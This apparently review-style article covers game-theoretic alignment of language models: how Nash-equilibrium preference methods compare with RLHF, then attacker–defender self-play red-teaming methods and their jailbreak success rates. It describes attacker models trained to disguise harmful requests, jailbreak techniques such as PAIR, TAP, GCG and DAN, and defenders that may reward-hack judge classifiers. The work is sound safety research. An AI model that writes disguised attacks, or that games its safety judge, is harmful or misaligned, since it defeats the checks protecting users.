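Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that the solution to the penalised game also solves a game without the penalty, in which neither player may move further from the reference policy than that solution does. The policy is therefore an ordinary equilibrium, but only among policies within that distance.

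### Condorcet winners

The remaining results are about whether the preference model's equilibrium is a good way to combine people's preferences, assuming the model is right. Most of them concern the game without a penalty.

A method is Condorcet consistent if it always gives the Condorcet winner whenever one exists. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* illustrates this with five people choosing a colour:

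- Two people prefer red to green and green to blue.
- Three people prefer blue to red and red to green.

Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, so the equilibrium policy always answers blue. Bradley-Terry scores fitted to evenly sampled comparisons rank the colours by average win rate, which is 70 per cent for red, 60 per cent for blue and 20 per cent for green. RLHF without a penalty therefore answers red. DPO also answers red, and Gölz and colleagues show that it is equivalent to RLHF in this idealised setting.

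Without green as an option, RLHF also produces blue. Adding green changes the result even though all five people prefer red to green. The example is relevant to language models because green could be a slightly worse paraphrase of red. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes how a model's samples often contain one answer in many wordings, so a fitted score can depend on how many versions of each answer happened to be in the data.

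*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* recommends maximal lotteries, the voting-theory counterpart of the equilibrium, partly because copies of an option do not affect them in this way. Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that no deterministic voting rule can meet a short list of conditions. The paper also cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only randomised rule to meet the main conditions, once these are adapted to random choice.

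The case against RLHF is weaker if developers first take a majority vote among annotators on each pair and train only on the winner, as many do. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the fitted scores then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule). Blue wins two contests, red one and green none, so RLHF answers blue without solving any game. In a three-way cycle, however, each response wins one contest, and the scores provide no principled way to divide probability among them.

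As in the earlier example with a 55 per cent majority, the majority's choice, blue, isn't obviously better than red, because two of the five people rank blue last and nobody ranks red last. Critics of rules based on average win rates object that picking compromises like red favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

With a KL penalty, the equilibrium is only approximately Condorcet consistent. With a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the regularised equilibrium answers blue about 64 per cent of the time, red 31 per cent and green 5 per cent. With τ = 0.01, it answers red only about once in 22,000 times.

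Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, examine how much the exact probabilities matter. They replace each preference probability t in the game with a payoff Ψ(t). The game remains Condorcet consistent if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(1/2) for every t above one half, and less than Ψ(1/2) for every t below it. A preference model that turns a 51 per cent majority into 90 per cent therefore preserves Condorcet consistency, as long as it keeps every majority above one half. Turning 51 per cent into 49 can break it. That error might change the answer completely, but by the error bound it adds at most 0.02 to the exploitability.

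### Cycles and the Smith set

If there is no Condorcet winner, the natural replacement is the Smith set, the smallest non-empty group of responses in which every member beats every response outside the group. A method is Smith consistent if it outputs only responses from this set. For example, if y1, y2 and y3 form a cycle and each of them beats y4, the Smith set consists of those three, and a Smith-consistent method never outputs y4.

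According to Shi and colleagues, Liu and colleagues proved that NLHF is Smith consistent if no two responses tie. The same work shows that RLHF is Smith consistent only if preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. It adds that the chance of such a fit vanishes if people's rankings are completely random, although real rankings are not.

For payoffs that are continuous at one half, Shi and colleagues prove that Smith consistency requires one further condition, Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2). Any payoff that meets both conditions also produces a mixed policy when there is no Condorcet winner. The ordinary win probability and the log-odds, log(t/(1 − t)), both qualify. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds is the difference between two scores, so the game with this payoff generalises RLHF.

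The extra condition amounts to antisymmetry, and Shi and colleagues point out that several preference models in use, including PairRM, do not guarantee it. Without it, the max-min policy can choose a response that loses to all the others. In the example with four responses, suppose that the winner of each contest in the cycle has a true win rate of 60 per cent, and that y4 wins 49 per cent of the time against each of the others. The model's estimates are all correct, except that it gives the loser of each contest in the cycle a win rate of 30 per cent instead of 40. Against an opponent that mixes y1, y2 and y3 equally, each of those three then scores an average of (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.3)/3 = 0.467, while y4 scores 0.49, and the max-min policy always answers y4.

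Developers can prevent this by querying the model in both orders and averaging P̂(y ≻ y') with 1 − P̂(y' ≻ y), which takes two queries per comparison instead of one.

Smith consistency is a fairly weak property, because a long cycle can bring poor responses into the Smith set. Consider three people with the rankings b > c > d > a, c > d > a > b, and a > b > c > d. Majorities prefer a to b, b to c, c to d and d to a, so all four responses are in the Smith set, although everyone prefers c to d. The equilibrium policy does better than Smith consistency requires, because it gives a, b and c a third of the time each and never gives d, which would win only a third of its comparisons against that mixture.

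### Matching the spread of preferences

A preference equilibrium mixes answers only when majorities form a cycle, although Munos and colleagues present it as better aligned with a diverse population. If 51 per cent of people prefer y1 to y2, the equilibrium policy always gives y1. Xiao and colleagues, whose 2024 work Shi and colleagues build on, object that this ignores almost half the population, and propose a standard called preference matching. Under this standard, when the Bradley-Terry model holds with scores r(y), the policy should give each response with probability proportional to exp(r(y)). In this example, it would give y1 51 per cent of the time and y2 49 per cent.

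Neither NLHF nor RLHF meets this standard without a penalty. Xiao and colleagues found a modified RLHF objective that meets it, but Shi and colleagues prove that no comparable fix exists for the NLHF game. They consider payoffs that are constant whenever a response is compared with itself and are otherwise a smooth function of the ratio between the two responses' target probabilities. No such payoff makes the target policy the unique solution for every possible target.

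The payoff is restricted to ratios because, under the Bradley-Terry model, annotators' comparisons reveal only the ratio of the two responses' target probabilities. A suitable payoff exists if the designer may also use the total number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown in practice.

The theorem does not cover games with a KL penalty, which spreads probability over more answers. Even with the penalty, no single penalty strength τ makes the equilibrium match every split in preferences. With two responses and a uniform reference policy, the regularised equilibrium reproduces a 51–49 split when τ = 0.25, but a 99–1 split requires τ = 0.11.

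Drawing several answers doesn't help the minority either. In the 51–49 case, ten samples from the unpenalised equilibrium policy are ten copies of y1, so people who prefer y2 never see it. *Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) studies policies that offer each user k answers. It shows that some policy can reach the paper's alignment standard at a rate of k/(k + 1), but proves that repeated sampling from the equilibrium policy does not meet that standard.

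Whether matching is desirable depends on the question. It represents minority views in the model's answers to political or aesthetic questions, but on a factual question it would make the model give a wrong answer as often as annotators mistakenly prefer it.

### Average utility and distortion

Majority preferences also don't reflect how much people care. To measure the resulting loss, Gölz and colleagues assume that each person has a utility u between 0 and 1 for every answer. Each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model, preferring x to y with probability σ(s · (u(x) − u(y))), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A larger s means that people more reliably choose the answer they value more. A method's distortion is the highest possible ratio of the best average utility that any allowed policy could reach to the average utility that the method achieves, so a distortion of 1 would be perfect.

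If people choose a worthless answer over an ideal one 1 per cent of the time, s is log 99, or about 4.6. With unlimited comparisons, the results are then:

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least 2.34 | At least 2.34 |
| NLHF | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF and DPO | More than 2.34, at most 5.50 | At least exponential in s in the worst case |

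The general formula for NLHF is (s/2) · (1 + e^(−s))/(1 − e^(−s)), and it holds for any choice of comparison pairs and any reference policy. So the equilibrium policy always achieves at least 43 per cent of the best average utility available within the KL limit.

The proof turns being hard to beat into a statement about utility. Gölz and colleagues bound the curved function σ by straight lines, which gives

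P(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ s · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)),

where U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(s) − 1/2)/s, about 0.107 here. The policy with the best average utility is one of the equilibrium policy's possible rivals. The equilibrium policy wins at least half the time against it, so U(π*)/4 must be at least ℓ times the best utility. The ratio between the two utilities is then at most 0.25/0.107, or 2.34.

The same inequality shows how much the guarantee weakens when the equilibrium is imperfect. If the best average utility is 0.5, an exact equilibrium policy achieves at least 0.213, but a policy with an exploitability of 0.05 under people's true preferences is guaranteed only 0.170. If the best average utility is 0.1, the same exploitability removes the guarantee.

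No method can do better with one comparison per person, because a vote doesn't show how strongly someone feels. Suppose that 18.7 per cent of people assign a utility of 1 to answer a and 0 to every other answer, while the rest assign 0 to answer a and 0.1 to every other answer. The population's choices then split evenly between any two answers. Answer a has an average utility of 0.187, against 0.081 for each alternative, but the comparisons don't distinguish it from the others.

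RLHF can do much worse under a KL limit because one score per answer cannot fit all the comparisons. Gölz and colleagues use a construction with three answers, and the following numbers are an example of it at s = 4.6. Five per cent of people value b at 1 and the other answers at 0. The rest value c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. People prefer a to b 70 per cent of the time, and a has an average utility of 0.21, compared with 0.05 for b. But if c appears in the data a hundred times as often as a or b, the scores depend mostly on comparisons with c. Since b beats c 5.9 per cent of the time and a beats c 5.1 per cent of the time, b gets a higher score than a. If the reference policy almost never gives c, a policy that stays close to it must choose mainly between a and b. RLHF chooses b, while NLHF uses the direct comparison and chooses a.

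This construction needs training comparisons that differ greatly from what the reference policy produces. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do if the comparisons come from the reference policy itself, as they often do in practice. They also show that RLHF's distortion has no upper bound if the two answers in a pair are not drawn independently. These are worst-case results, so they don't show that RLHF loses this much on real data. The analysis also treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers. Results can be good on average but very poor for a minority, and Gölz and colleagues leave fairness to future work.

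### Rival answers and hostile prompts

In all of these results, the opponent chooses answers, while the prompts come from a fixed distribution that neither player can influence. An attacker's prompts may be extremely rare in that distribution or missing from it. If attacks make up one prompt in 10,000, giving the worst possible answer to all of them adds at most 0.00005 to a policy's average exploitability.

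A win rate also doesn't measure whether an answer is acceptable. If the only options are to answer a dangerous request in detail or refuse, and the preference model favours the detailed answer 60 per cent of the time, the equilibrium policy always gives the detailed answer. Its exploitability on that prompt is zero, because no rival answer beats it. The red-teaming game, where the opponent writes the prompt, addresses resistance to hostile prompts.

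## How do attacker and defender models train against each other?

Recent methods for the red-teaming game train both the attacker and the defender by reinforcement learning, and a judge model evaluates the outcome of each exchange. The methods differ in whether the attacker's reward is exactly the defender's loss, and in whether one set of weights plays both roles.

### The common loop

Each round of training has five steps:

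1. Draw a seed request from a dataset that labels every request as harmful or harmless.
2. The attacker rewrites the request, keeping its meaning but disguising which kind it is.
3. The defender answers the rewritten request without seeing the seed.
4. The judge assesses the answer, and usually also checks that the rewrite kept the meaning of the seed.
5. Reinforcement learning updates both players according to the verdict.

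Some seeds are harmless, so the defender can't win by refusing everything, and the attacker can also win by making a harmless request look suspicious enough that the defender refuses it.

Earlier methods trained one player at a time. Perez and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by reinforcement learning against a fixed defender. A developer can then train the defender on the successful attacks and repeat the process. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) describes this cycle as the standard procedure. Multi-round automatic red-teaming, or MART (Ge and colleagues, 2023), is another of these earlier methods. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) lists it among methods whose attackers are partly fixed or work offline.

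An attacker that trains against a fixed defender gains little from varying its attacks, because the defender never learns to resist the ones that work. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted attacks into 35 known tactics. A single tactic accounted for 86.3 per cent of the attacks when the defender was fixed, but no tactic accounted for more than 30 per cent when the defender learned at the same time.

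### One model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, the method of Liu and colleagues, uses a single model as both attacker and defender, with instructions that tell it which role to play. In each role the model reasons before it writes, and the opponent sees only the final text. The judge is WildGuard, a classifier that labels whether the rewritten request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful, and whether the answer is a refusal.

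The defender gains points for a harmless answer and loses them for a harmful one. It also gains points for refusing harmful requests and for not refusing harmless ones, and loses them otherwise. The attacker receives the opposite amount. If each of the two parts is worth one point, the payoffs are:

| Rewritten request | Defender's answer | Defender | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Refusal | +2 | −2 |
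| Harmful | Safe answer that isn't a refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful | Harmful answer | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | Safe answer | +2 | −2 |
| Harmless | Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Harmless | Harmful answer | 0 | 0 |

Both roles can earn an additional reward for using the required format, and the attacker also earns one if its rewrite has the same label as the seed. When one role earns these rewards, the other doesn't lose the same amount, so the game the model actually plays is only approximately zero-sum.

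The model trains on 26,000 seeds, half of them harmless, with a reinforcement learning algorithm called Re++. For every output, the algorithm subtracts the KL penalty from the reward and compares the result with the average. Liu and colleagues compute this average separately for each role, which they found was critical for one model to learn from opposite rewards.

These payoffs don't reward well-written answers. When Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B on the game alone, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent. They therefore mixed in ordinary fine-tuning on 30,000 of the original model's answers, which raised the win rate to 38.1 per cent but lost some of the safety gain. They measured safety on WildJailbreak, a dataset of harmful and harmless requests in plain and disguised forms. The model gave harmful answers to 74.2 per cent of its adversarial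 harmful prompts before training, 27.2 per cent after the game alone and 37.2 per cent with the extra fine-tuning.

The abstract claims safety improvements of "up to 95%", which matches Llama-3.1-8B's relative reduction on plain harmful requests, from 6.3 to 0.3 per cent. On WildJailbreak's disguised requests, the same model went from 67.5 to 21.4 per cent. Its AlpacaEval win rate also fell, from 24.7 to 21.4 per cent.

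### Separate models that learn together

AdvGame, which Paulus and colleagues developed at Meta, trains two separate models at the same time. Instead of scoring answers one by one, its judge compares them in pairs:

1. The attacker writes two versions of the same seed request.
2. The defender gives two answers to each version.
3. The judge picks the better answer to each version, and the defender trains on these choices.
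4. The judge compares the two versions by the better answer that each received, and the attacker trains on that choice.

Because of the fourth step, an attack has to spoil the better of two answers, so it earns little credit if the defender lapses only occasionally. A version of the seed that changes its meaning always loses to one that doesn't.

For a harmful request, the judge picks the answer that is the better "deflection", meaning one that gives safe information on a related subject. Self-RedTeam would give a higher reward to a plain refusal. For a harmless request, the judge picks the more helpful answer.

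Both models learn from these choices with DPO or IPO, and each has a KL penalty that holds it near its own starting model. The training text comes from copies of the two models, and each copy's weights are a moving average of its model's past weights. Paulus and colleagues present this averaging as an approximation to Nash-MD's mixture with the reference policy, although it is closer to Nash-EMA. With a decay rate of 0.95, in the usual sense that each update keeps 95% of the old average, the average covers roughly the last 20 updates.

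Paulus and colleagues show that this game has a unique equilibrium if both policies are tabular. The defender's problem can be solved one prompt at a time, and the KL penalty makes the best policy for each prompt unique. The attacker then has only one best reply to that defender. However, their solution lets the defender's answer depend on the seed and its label as well as the prompt, while a real defender sees only the prompt. If the attacker can produce the same prompt from a harmful seed and a harmless one, the defender's best answer depends on how often the attacker does each, so the defender's problem can no longer be solved independently of the attacker's behaviour.

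### Separate models that take turns

Wen and colleagues' MAGIC method also uses two models, but it freezes the attacker while the defender trains for a number of steps, then freezes the defender while the attacker trains, and repeats. This follows the order of play in a sequential game, where the defender should have a best answer to every possible prompt and the attacker should choose prompts by anticipating those answers.

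The models train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the learning player produces a group of outputs for the same input. Each output is weighted by its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose six of eight answers earn +2 and the other two earn −2. The average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.73, so the update raises the good answers with a weight of 0.58 each and lowers the bad ones with a weight of 1.73 each. If all eight earn the same reward, every weight is zero, so a defender that never fails against the current attacker stops improving.

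The rewards are nearly the same as in Self-RedTeam, with the newer classifier Qwen3Guard as judge, but one difference is that the reward for refusing depends on the seed's label instead of the judge's classification of the rewrite. Wen and colleagues also prepare the attacker much more before self-play. Because ordinary instruction-tuned models often refuse to write attacks, they first fine-tune the attacker on 8,800 known attacks that cover 20 rewriting strategies, together with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to connect each seed to its attack. They also use 20,000 harmless requests to train it for the other half of its task.

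*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains an evaluator as well as an attacker and a defender, updating the three in turn with GRPO. The defender earns −1 for an unsafe answer, 0 for a plain refusal and +1 for a safe and helpful answer. The attacker also targets models from other families and is penalized for attacks that resemble its own earlier successes. The evaluator learns from the majority votes of several other models, which limits how far the attacker and defender can shift its judgments.

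Tan and colleagues report that, after ten rounds of training, the share of successful attacks against Qwen3-14B fell from 13.9 to 4.4 per cent on AIR-Bench 2024 and from 31.5 to 4.6 per cent on JailBreakBench. Qwen3-14B's scores on four tests of coding, science, mathematics and instruction following stayed within one point of their starting values. The attacker's success rate against the original Qwen3-8B rose from 21.8 to 67.8 per cent. The evidence for the evaluator is weaker because its test set contains only answers on which two labelling procedures agreed, which excludes many of the doubtful cases where a better evaluator would matter most.

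### Separate adapters on a frozen model

Two full models take a lot of memory. *The Attacker in the Mirror* (La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) presents Anchored Bipolicy Self-Play, which keeps one frozen base model and trains a small adapter for each role. The adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to each chosen weight matrix and trains only those two matrices. Each adapter has 0.9 to 3.3 per cent as many parameters as the base model. The method uses the same rewards, seeds, judge and algorithm as Self-RedTeam.

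Training the adapters can fail suddenly. With the larger of two adapter sizes, the 7-billion-parameter model was safer than the original after 50 steps but had collapsed by step 100. It then complied with only 3 per cent of the harmless requests in XSTest that look dangerous. La Malfa and colleagues report that collapsed models typically produce nonsense, such as long rows of exclamation marks. They used the smaller adapter for their main 7B results.

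### Four sets of results for the same model

All four groups tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and its Self-RedTeam version. In the table, the attack success rate is the share of WildJailbreak's disguised harmful prompts that drew a harmful answer. The next two columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered.

| Tested by | Model | Attack success | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless | AlpacaEval |
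|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Original | 86.4% | 99.2% | 94.8% | 33.4% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 48.9% | 97.9% | 96.0% | 34.9% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Original | 69.6% | 100.0% | 82.4% | 29.9% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 41.1% | 98.4% | 82.8% | 28.6% |
| | AdvGame | 8.5% | 94.4% | 81.2% | 27.6% |
| Wen and colleagues | Original | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 33.7% |
| | Self-RedTeam | 44.2% | 98.0% | 90.4% | 34.3% |
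| | MAGIC | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% | 33.2% |
| La Malfa and colleagues | Original | 89.7% | 99.2% | 91.2% | – |
| | Self-RedTeam | 72.6% | 99.2% | 88.8% | – |
| | Separate adapters | 75.6% | 98.8% | 88.4% | – |

The groups report attack success rates of 70 to 90 per cent for the original model and 41 to 73 per cent for Self-RedTeam, although they nominally tested the same models on the same benchmark. They used different judges and test settings, so only comparisons within one group's rows are reliable. Within each group, training reduced successful attacks and had little effect on responses to harmless requests.

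The drawbacks are larger on other models. AdvGame reduced the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B from 58.6 to 6.4 per cent, but the model answered only 69.9 per cent of WildJailbreak's harmless prompts, down from 98.8. Paulus and colleagues describe compliance as slightly reduced, which understates the drop. Llama's score on Arena-Hard rose, though, from 33.6 to 41.0. MAGIC reduced the attack success rate of Qwen2.5-14B from 58.3 to 7.6 per cent, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 38.1 to 31.0 per cent. In the same comparison, Self-RedTeam raised the win rate to 42.5 per cent.

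The MAGIC results also show how much can depend on the judge. Qwen3Guard supplied the training rewards and judged most of the tests. On the plain requests of HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, it judged 25.0 per cent of the original 7B model's answers harmful. GPT-4o judged 25.6 per cent harmful in a separate test without rewritten prompts. After training with MAGIC, Qwen3Guard's figure fell to 1.9 per cent and GPT-4o's to 13.4 per cent. The separate test may have used different settings, but they made almost no difference to the original model's result.

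Self-RedTeam, which trained with WildGuard, shows a similar gap (4.7 and 19.4 per cent), so the quirks of Qwen3Guard can't be the whole explanation. The two classifiers may share a blind spot that training against either one exploits. This weakens one of Liu and colleagues' arguments that their model isn't reward hacking, namely that a model trained with Qwen3Guard also does well when WildGuard judges it. Their tests with less closely related judges, including GPT-4o, also show improvement and are better evidence.

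### Should the attacker's reward be the defender's loss?

Paulus and colleagues object to zero-sum rewards because a defender can fail in ways unrelated to safety. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, the attacker can succeed by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither a good deflection nor a helpful answer. They argue that this makes the attacker's task too easy and that the resulting defender will not be robust.

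They swap the players' goals instead of reversing the sign. On a harmful seed, the defender tries to deflect and the attacker tries to get a compliant answer. On a harmless seed, the defender tries to comply and the attacker tries to get a deflection. Gibberish is bad both as a compliant answer and as a deflection, so neither player gains from it. The attacker does best when the defender mistakes one kind of request for the other.

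Whether the objection applies to Self-RedTeam depends on how the judge labels gibberish. If the judge labels it harmless and not a refusal, the payoffs above give the attacker 0 for causing it on a harmful request, which is better than the −2 for a refusal but worse than the +2 for a harmful answer. On a harmless request, the attacker gets −2 for causing gibberish, the same as losing outright. A larger problem under this labeling is that the defender gets the full reward for answering harmless requests with gibberish.

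The objection is much stronger if the judge classifies gibberish as harmful, because the attacker then receives the full +2 on harmful requests. The collapsed adapter suggests that this can happen. Its measured attack success rate was 81 to 100 per cent on the tests with a reported rate. If it collapsed in the typical way, those tests counted rows of exclamation marks as successful attacks.

The experiments don't isolate the effect of zero-sum rewards. The closest comparison is between Self-RedTeam and a version of AdvGame that uses GRPO and scores answers individually. On Qwen2.5-7B, this version reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak to 22.3 per cent, compared with 41.1 for Self-RedTeam, but on HarmBench's fixed adversarial prompts the two were close, at 14.9 and 16.8. The two methods also use different judges, and only AdvGame gives the attacker and defender separate weights.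 In MAGIC, the rewards are zero-sum apart from a format bonus for the attacker, but the defender still became much harder to attack without losing the ability to answer.

In the idealised game, where the defender can find the best response to each prompt separately, the choice of attacker reward doesn't affect the defender. The choice does matter for a neural network, because it determines which prompts the network trains on. Training against an attacker that specialises in making the defender produce gibberish would teach the defender to write coherently under odd prompts, but little about recognising a disguised harmful request.

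### Do shared weights weaken the attacker?

La Malfa and colleagues argue that one set of weights can't properly play both sides, because each update for the defender also changes the attacker. Let r be the defender's reward, y_A the attack and y_D the answer. With shared weights θ, the objectives are

J_D(θ) = average of r(y_A, y_D) and J_A(θ) = average of −r(y_A, y_D),

where the same model produces both texts. They then consider a small step along the defender's gradient. To first order, the attacker's objective changes by the step size η times the inner product of the two gradients. If the gradients point in similar directions, they say, improving the defender also raises the attacker's objective, and the game loses its adversarial pressure.

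This can't happen as stated, because J_A = −J_D for every θ and the two full gradients are therefore always opposite. Their inner product is −‖∇J_D‖², which is never positive, and their sum is zero, so a model that followed both equally would not move.

The argument can be repaired, because Self-RedTeam doesn't follow the full gradients. It updates each role only through the text that the role wrote:

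g_D = average of r · ∇log π(y_D | y_A) and g_A = average of −r · ∇log π(y_A).

The sum that La Malfa and colleagues print is g_D + g_A, which need not be zero. The full gradient of the attacker's objective is g_A − g_D, so a defender step along g_D changes that objective by

η(⟨g_A, g_D⟩ − ‖g_D‖²).

The term −‖g_D‖² is the effect of a better defence and would appear with separate weights too. Sharing weights adds the term ⟨g_A, g_D⟩. If it is negative, learning to defend makes the model worse at writing attacks, as the paper claims. If it is positive, the two skills help each other, perhaps because both require the model to recognise the intent behind a disguised request. The attacker's objective rises overall only if ⟨g_A, g_D⟩ exceeds ‖g_D‖². Only experiments can show which of these happens.

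The paper also points out that when the defender resists an attack, the update makes that attack less likely, so the model learns to avoid prompts it already handles. But an attacker with its own weights would do the same, since any attacker learns by producing failed attacks less often. In addition, Self-RedTeam compares rewards with the average for each role, so its updates differ from the simple sum in the argument.

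Paulus and colleagues have a more direct objection to using one model as both attacker and defender. They argue that a model that writes harmful attacks when given the right instructions is necessarily unsafe as a defender. A developer who released the shared model would also be releasing the trained attacker.

The evidence that shared attackers are weaker comes from cross-play. La Malfa and colleagues took 100 harmful requests and set each method's attacker against the other method's defender, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. They also tried both attackers on the original model. The table gives the share of requests on which the attack succeeded:

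| Attacker | Against the other method's defender, 3B | 7B | Against the original model, 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate adapters | 17% | 18% | 35% | 24% |
| Shared model (Self-RedTeam) | 6% | 6% | 18% | 9% |

In the first two columns of results, both the attackers and the defenders differ, so either could explain the gap. When both attackers face the original model, the adapters' attacker still succeeds about twice as often or more.

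The shared attacker is weaker, but sharing may not be the cause, because Self-RedTeam also changes all of a model's weights, while the adapters leave the base model intact. At 3B, the shared model's average score on five reasoning tests fell from 74.5 to 67.1 per cent, compared with 73.8 for the adapters' defender, so the shared model may have lost general ability. GPT-5.4's analysis of the attacks also suggests this, since the shared attacker at 3B often produced remarks about how to improve a prompt instead of writing an attack. A cleaner test of sharing would compare two separate adapters with a single adapter that plays both roles.

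The advantage of separation also shrinks as the models grow. At 3B, the adapters' defender was safer than Self-RedTeam on all seven tests of harmful requests, but at 14B, Self-RedTeam was safer on five of them. Disguised attacks succeeded against it 5.6 per cent of the time on HarmBench and 66.1 per cent on WildJailbreak, compared with 9.3 and 70.6 per cent for the adapters. Plain harmful requests from WildGuardTest succeeded against the adapters' defender 2.2 per cent of the time, slightly more often than against the untrained model (1.7 per cent). If opposing gradients were a basic obstacle, the damage should persist at 14B. Perhaps a larger network has enough capacity to keep the roles separate.

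### What does training the attacker add?

Three of the papers compare a defender trained against a learning attacker with one trained against fixed attacks, and their results disagree. In Self-RedTeam, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak for the 14B model was 50.5 per cent with fixed attacks and 37.2 per cent with self-play, with the extra fine-tuning in both cases. In AdvGame, the rate on the same benchmark for Qwen2.5-7B was 16.6 per cent when the attacker learned only the required format and 8.5 per cent when it learned to attack.

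In MAGIC, by contrast, attacks succeeded less often against the defender trained with a frozen attacker, at 12.7 per cent compared with 19.8 per cent for the full method, in which the attacker also learns. But that defender answered only 81.2 per cent of XSTest's harmless requests, compared with 94.5 per cent, and its AlpacaEval win rate was 23.5 per cent, compared with 33.2 per cent. In this experiment, the learning attacker made the defender more discriminating and less inclined to refuse. The frozen attacker had already learned 20 strategies through fine-tuning, which may explain why training it further did not make the defender safer.

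In AdvGame, two choices that have little to do with the opponent mattered more than whether the attacker learned:

| AdvGame on Qwen2.5-7B | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method with DPO | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% |
| Attacker doesn't learn to attack | 5.1% | 16.6% | 15.0% |
| Judge scores answers one at a time | 14.1% | 30.8% | 20.7% |
| Current models generate the training text, without averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% | 25.0% |

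The figures are attack success rates on fixed adversarial prompts. DAN is a collection of prompts that people have used against chatbots. Without the averaged models, AdvGame did worse than Self-RedTeam on HarmBench and WildJailbreak. Paulus and colleagues suggest that averaging prevents the models from overfitting to recent changes. The theorems about average policies don't explain the improvement, because AdvGame uses the averaged copies only to generate training text.

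Wen and colleagues also tested attackers and defenders from different stages of training against each other. Attackers improved early on, then defenders caught up and the results settled, which they describe as an equilibrium. The plateau alone does not establish this, because it would also appear if the attacker had stopped finding new attacks or stopped receiving a useful training signal.

### Results against adaptive attackers

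Besides using fixed prompts, Paulus and colleagues ran three established attack methods directly against each trained model. PAIR and TAP have a language model revise its prompt repeatedly in response to the target's answers. GCG uses the target's gradients to search for strings that need not be readable. They also tried AdvGame's own attacker, which wrote ten prompts per request and succeeded if any of them worked. The table gives the share of HarmBench requests on which each attack succeeded:

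| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 45.0% | 37.2% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 23.7% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker | 55.6% | 40.9% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 15.9% | 9.7% |

AdvGame's defender resists readable attacks far better than Self-RedTeam's, including attacks from methods not used in its training. The two are about equally resistant to GCG, whose attacks are unreadable. This is consistent with AdvGame's setup, in which a KL penalty keeps the attacker close to ordinary language, so the defender rarely trains on anything else. On Qwen, GCG succeeded 25.3 per cent of the time, compared with 4.7 per cent for HarmBench's fixed adversarial prompts.

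MAGIC's defender also improved against attackers that adapt to it, though by a smaller margin. With GPT-4o as the judge, PAIR's success rate on HarmBench requests fell from 44.4 to 25.3 per cent against Qwen2.5-7B, and TAP's fell from 63.8 to 35.6 per cent. AutoDAN-Turbo, a stronger automated method, still succeeded on 54.7 per cent of requests, down from 75.0 per cent.

Attacks spread over longer conversations remain the hardest to defend against. X-Teaming plans an attack over several turns and tries several plans for each request. Liu and colleagues found that it succeeded on 88 per cent of requests against the original Qwen2.5-7B and 80 per cent after Self-RedTeam training. Wen and colleagues counted an attack as successful if any of ten plans worked, and reported success rates of 94.9 per cent against the original model, 89.9 per cent against Self-RedTeam and 85.4 per cent against MAGIC.

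## What does the safety theorem for red-teaming games prove?

Liu and colleagues prove that if the attacker and defender in an idealised red-teaming game reach a Nash equilibrium, the defender answers every prompt safely. Their proof works for a defender with one fixed answer to each prompt. A language model picks its answers at random, and at equilibrium it may still give unsafe answers to prompts that the attacker never sends. Wen and colleagues rule this out with a stricter definition of equilibrium, which itself requires the best answer to every prompt. Neither theorem shows that training reaches an equilibrium.

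### The proof by contradiction

The idealised game is simpler than the one Self-RedTeam uses in training. The attacker sends a prompt x, the defender replies with an answer y, and a judge gives the answer a score r(x, y). An unsafe answer scores −1 and a safe answer scores between 0 and 1. A refusal scores 0 because it is safe but unhelpful. The defender tries to raise the average score and the attacker tries to lower it, so the game is zero-sum.

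Suppose that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, but the defender gives an unsafe answer to some prompt x₀. The contradiction takes three steps:

1. An attacker that always sent x₀ would bring the average score down to −1. The equilibrium attacker must do at least as well, so the average score at equilibrium is −1.
2. A defender that refused everything would average 0 against the same attacker.
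3. The defender could therefore gain a full point by refusing everything, which is impossible at an equilibrium.

The theorem applies the general guarantee for zero-sum games to safety. The defender can always refuse, so the value of the game is at least 0. A defender that answers some prompt x₀ unsafely can't guarantee itself a payoff of 0, because an attacker could send x₀ every time. The proof requires only that the attacker was free to send x₀ and would have gained by doing so, even if it never sent x₀ during training.

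### What the proof requires

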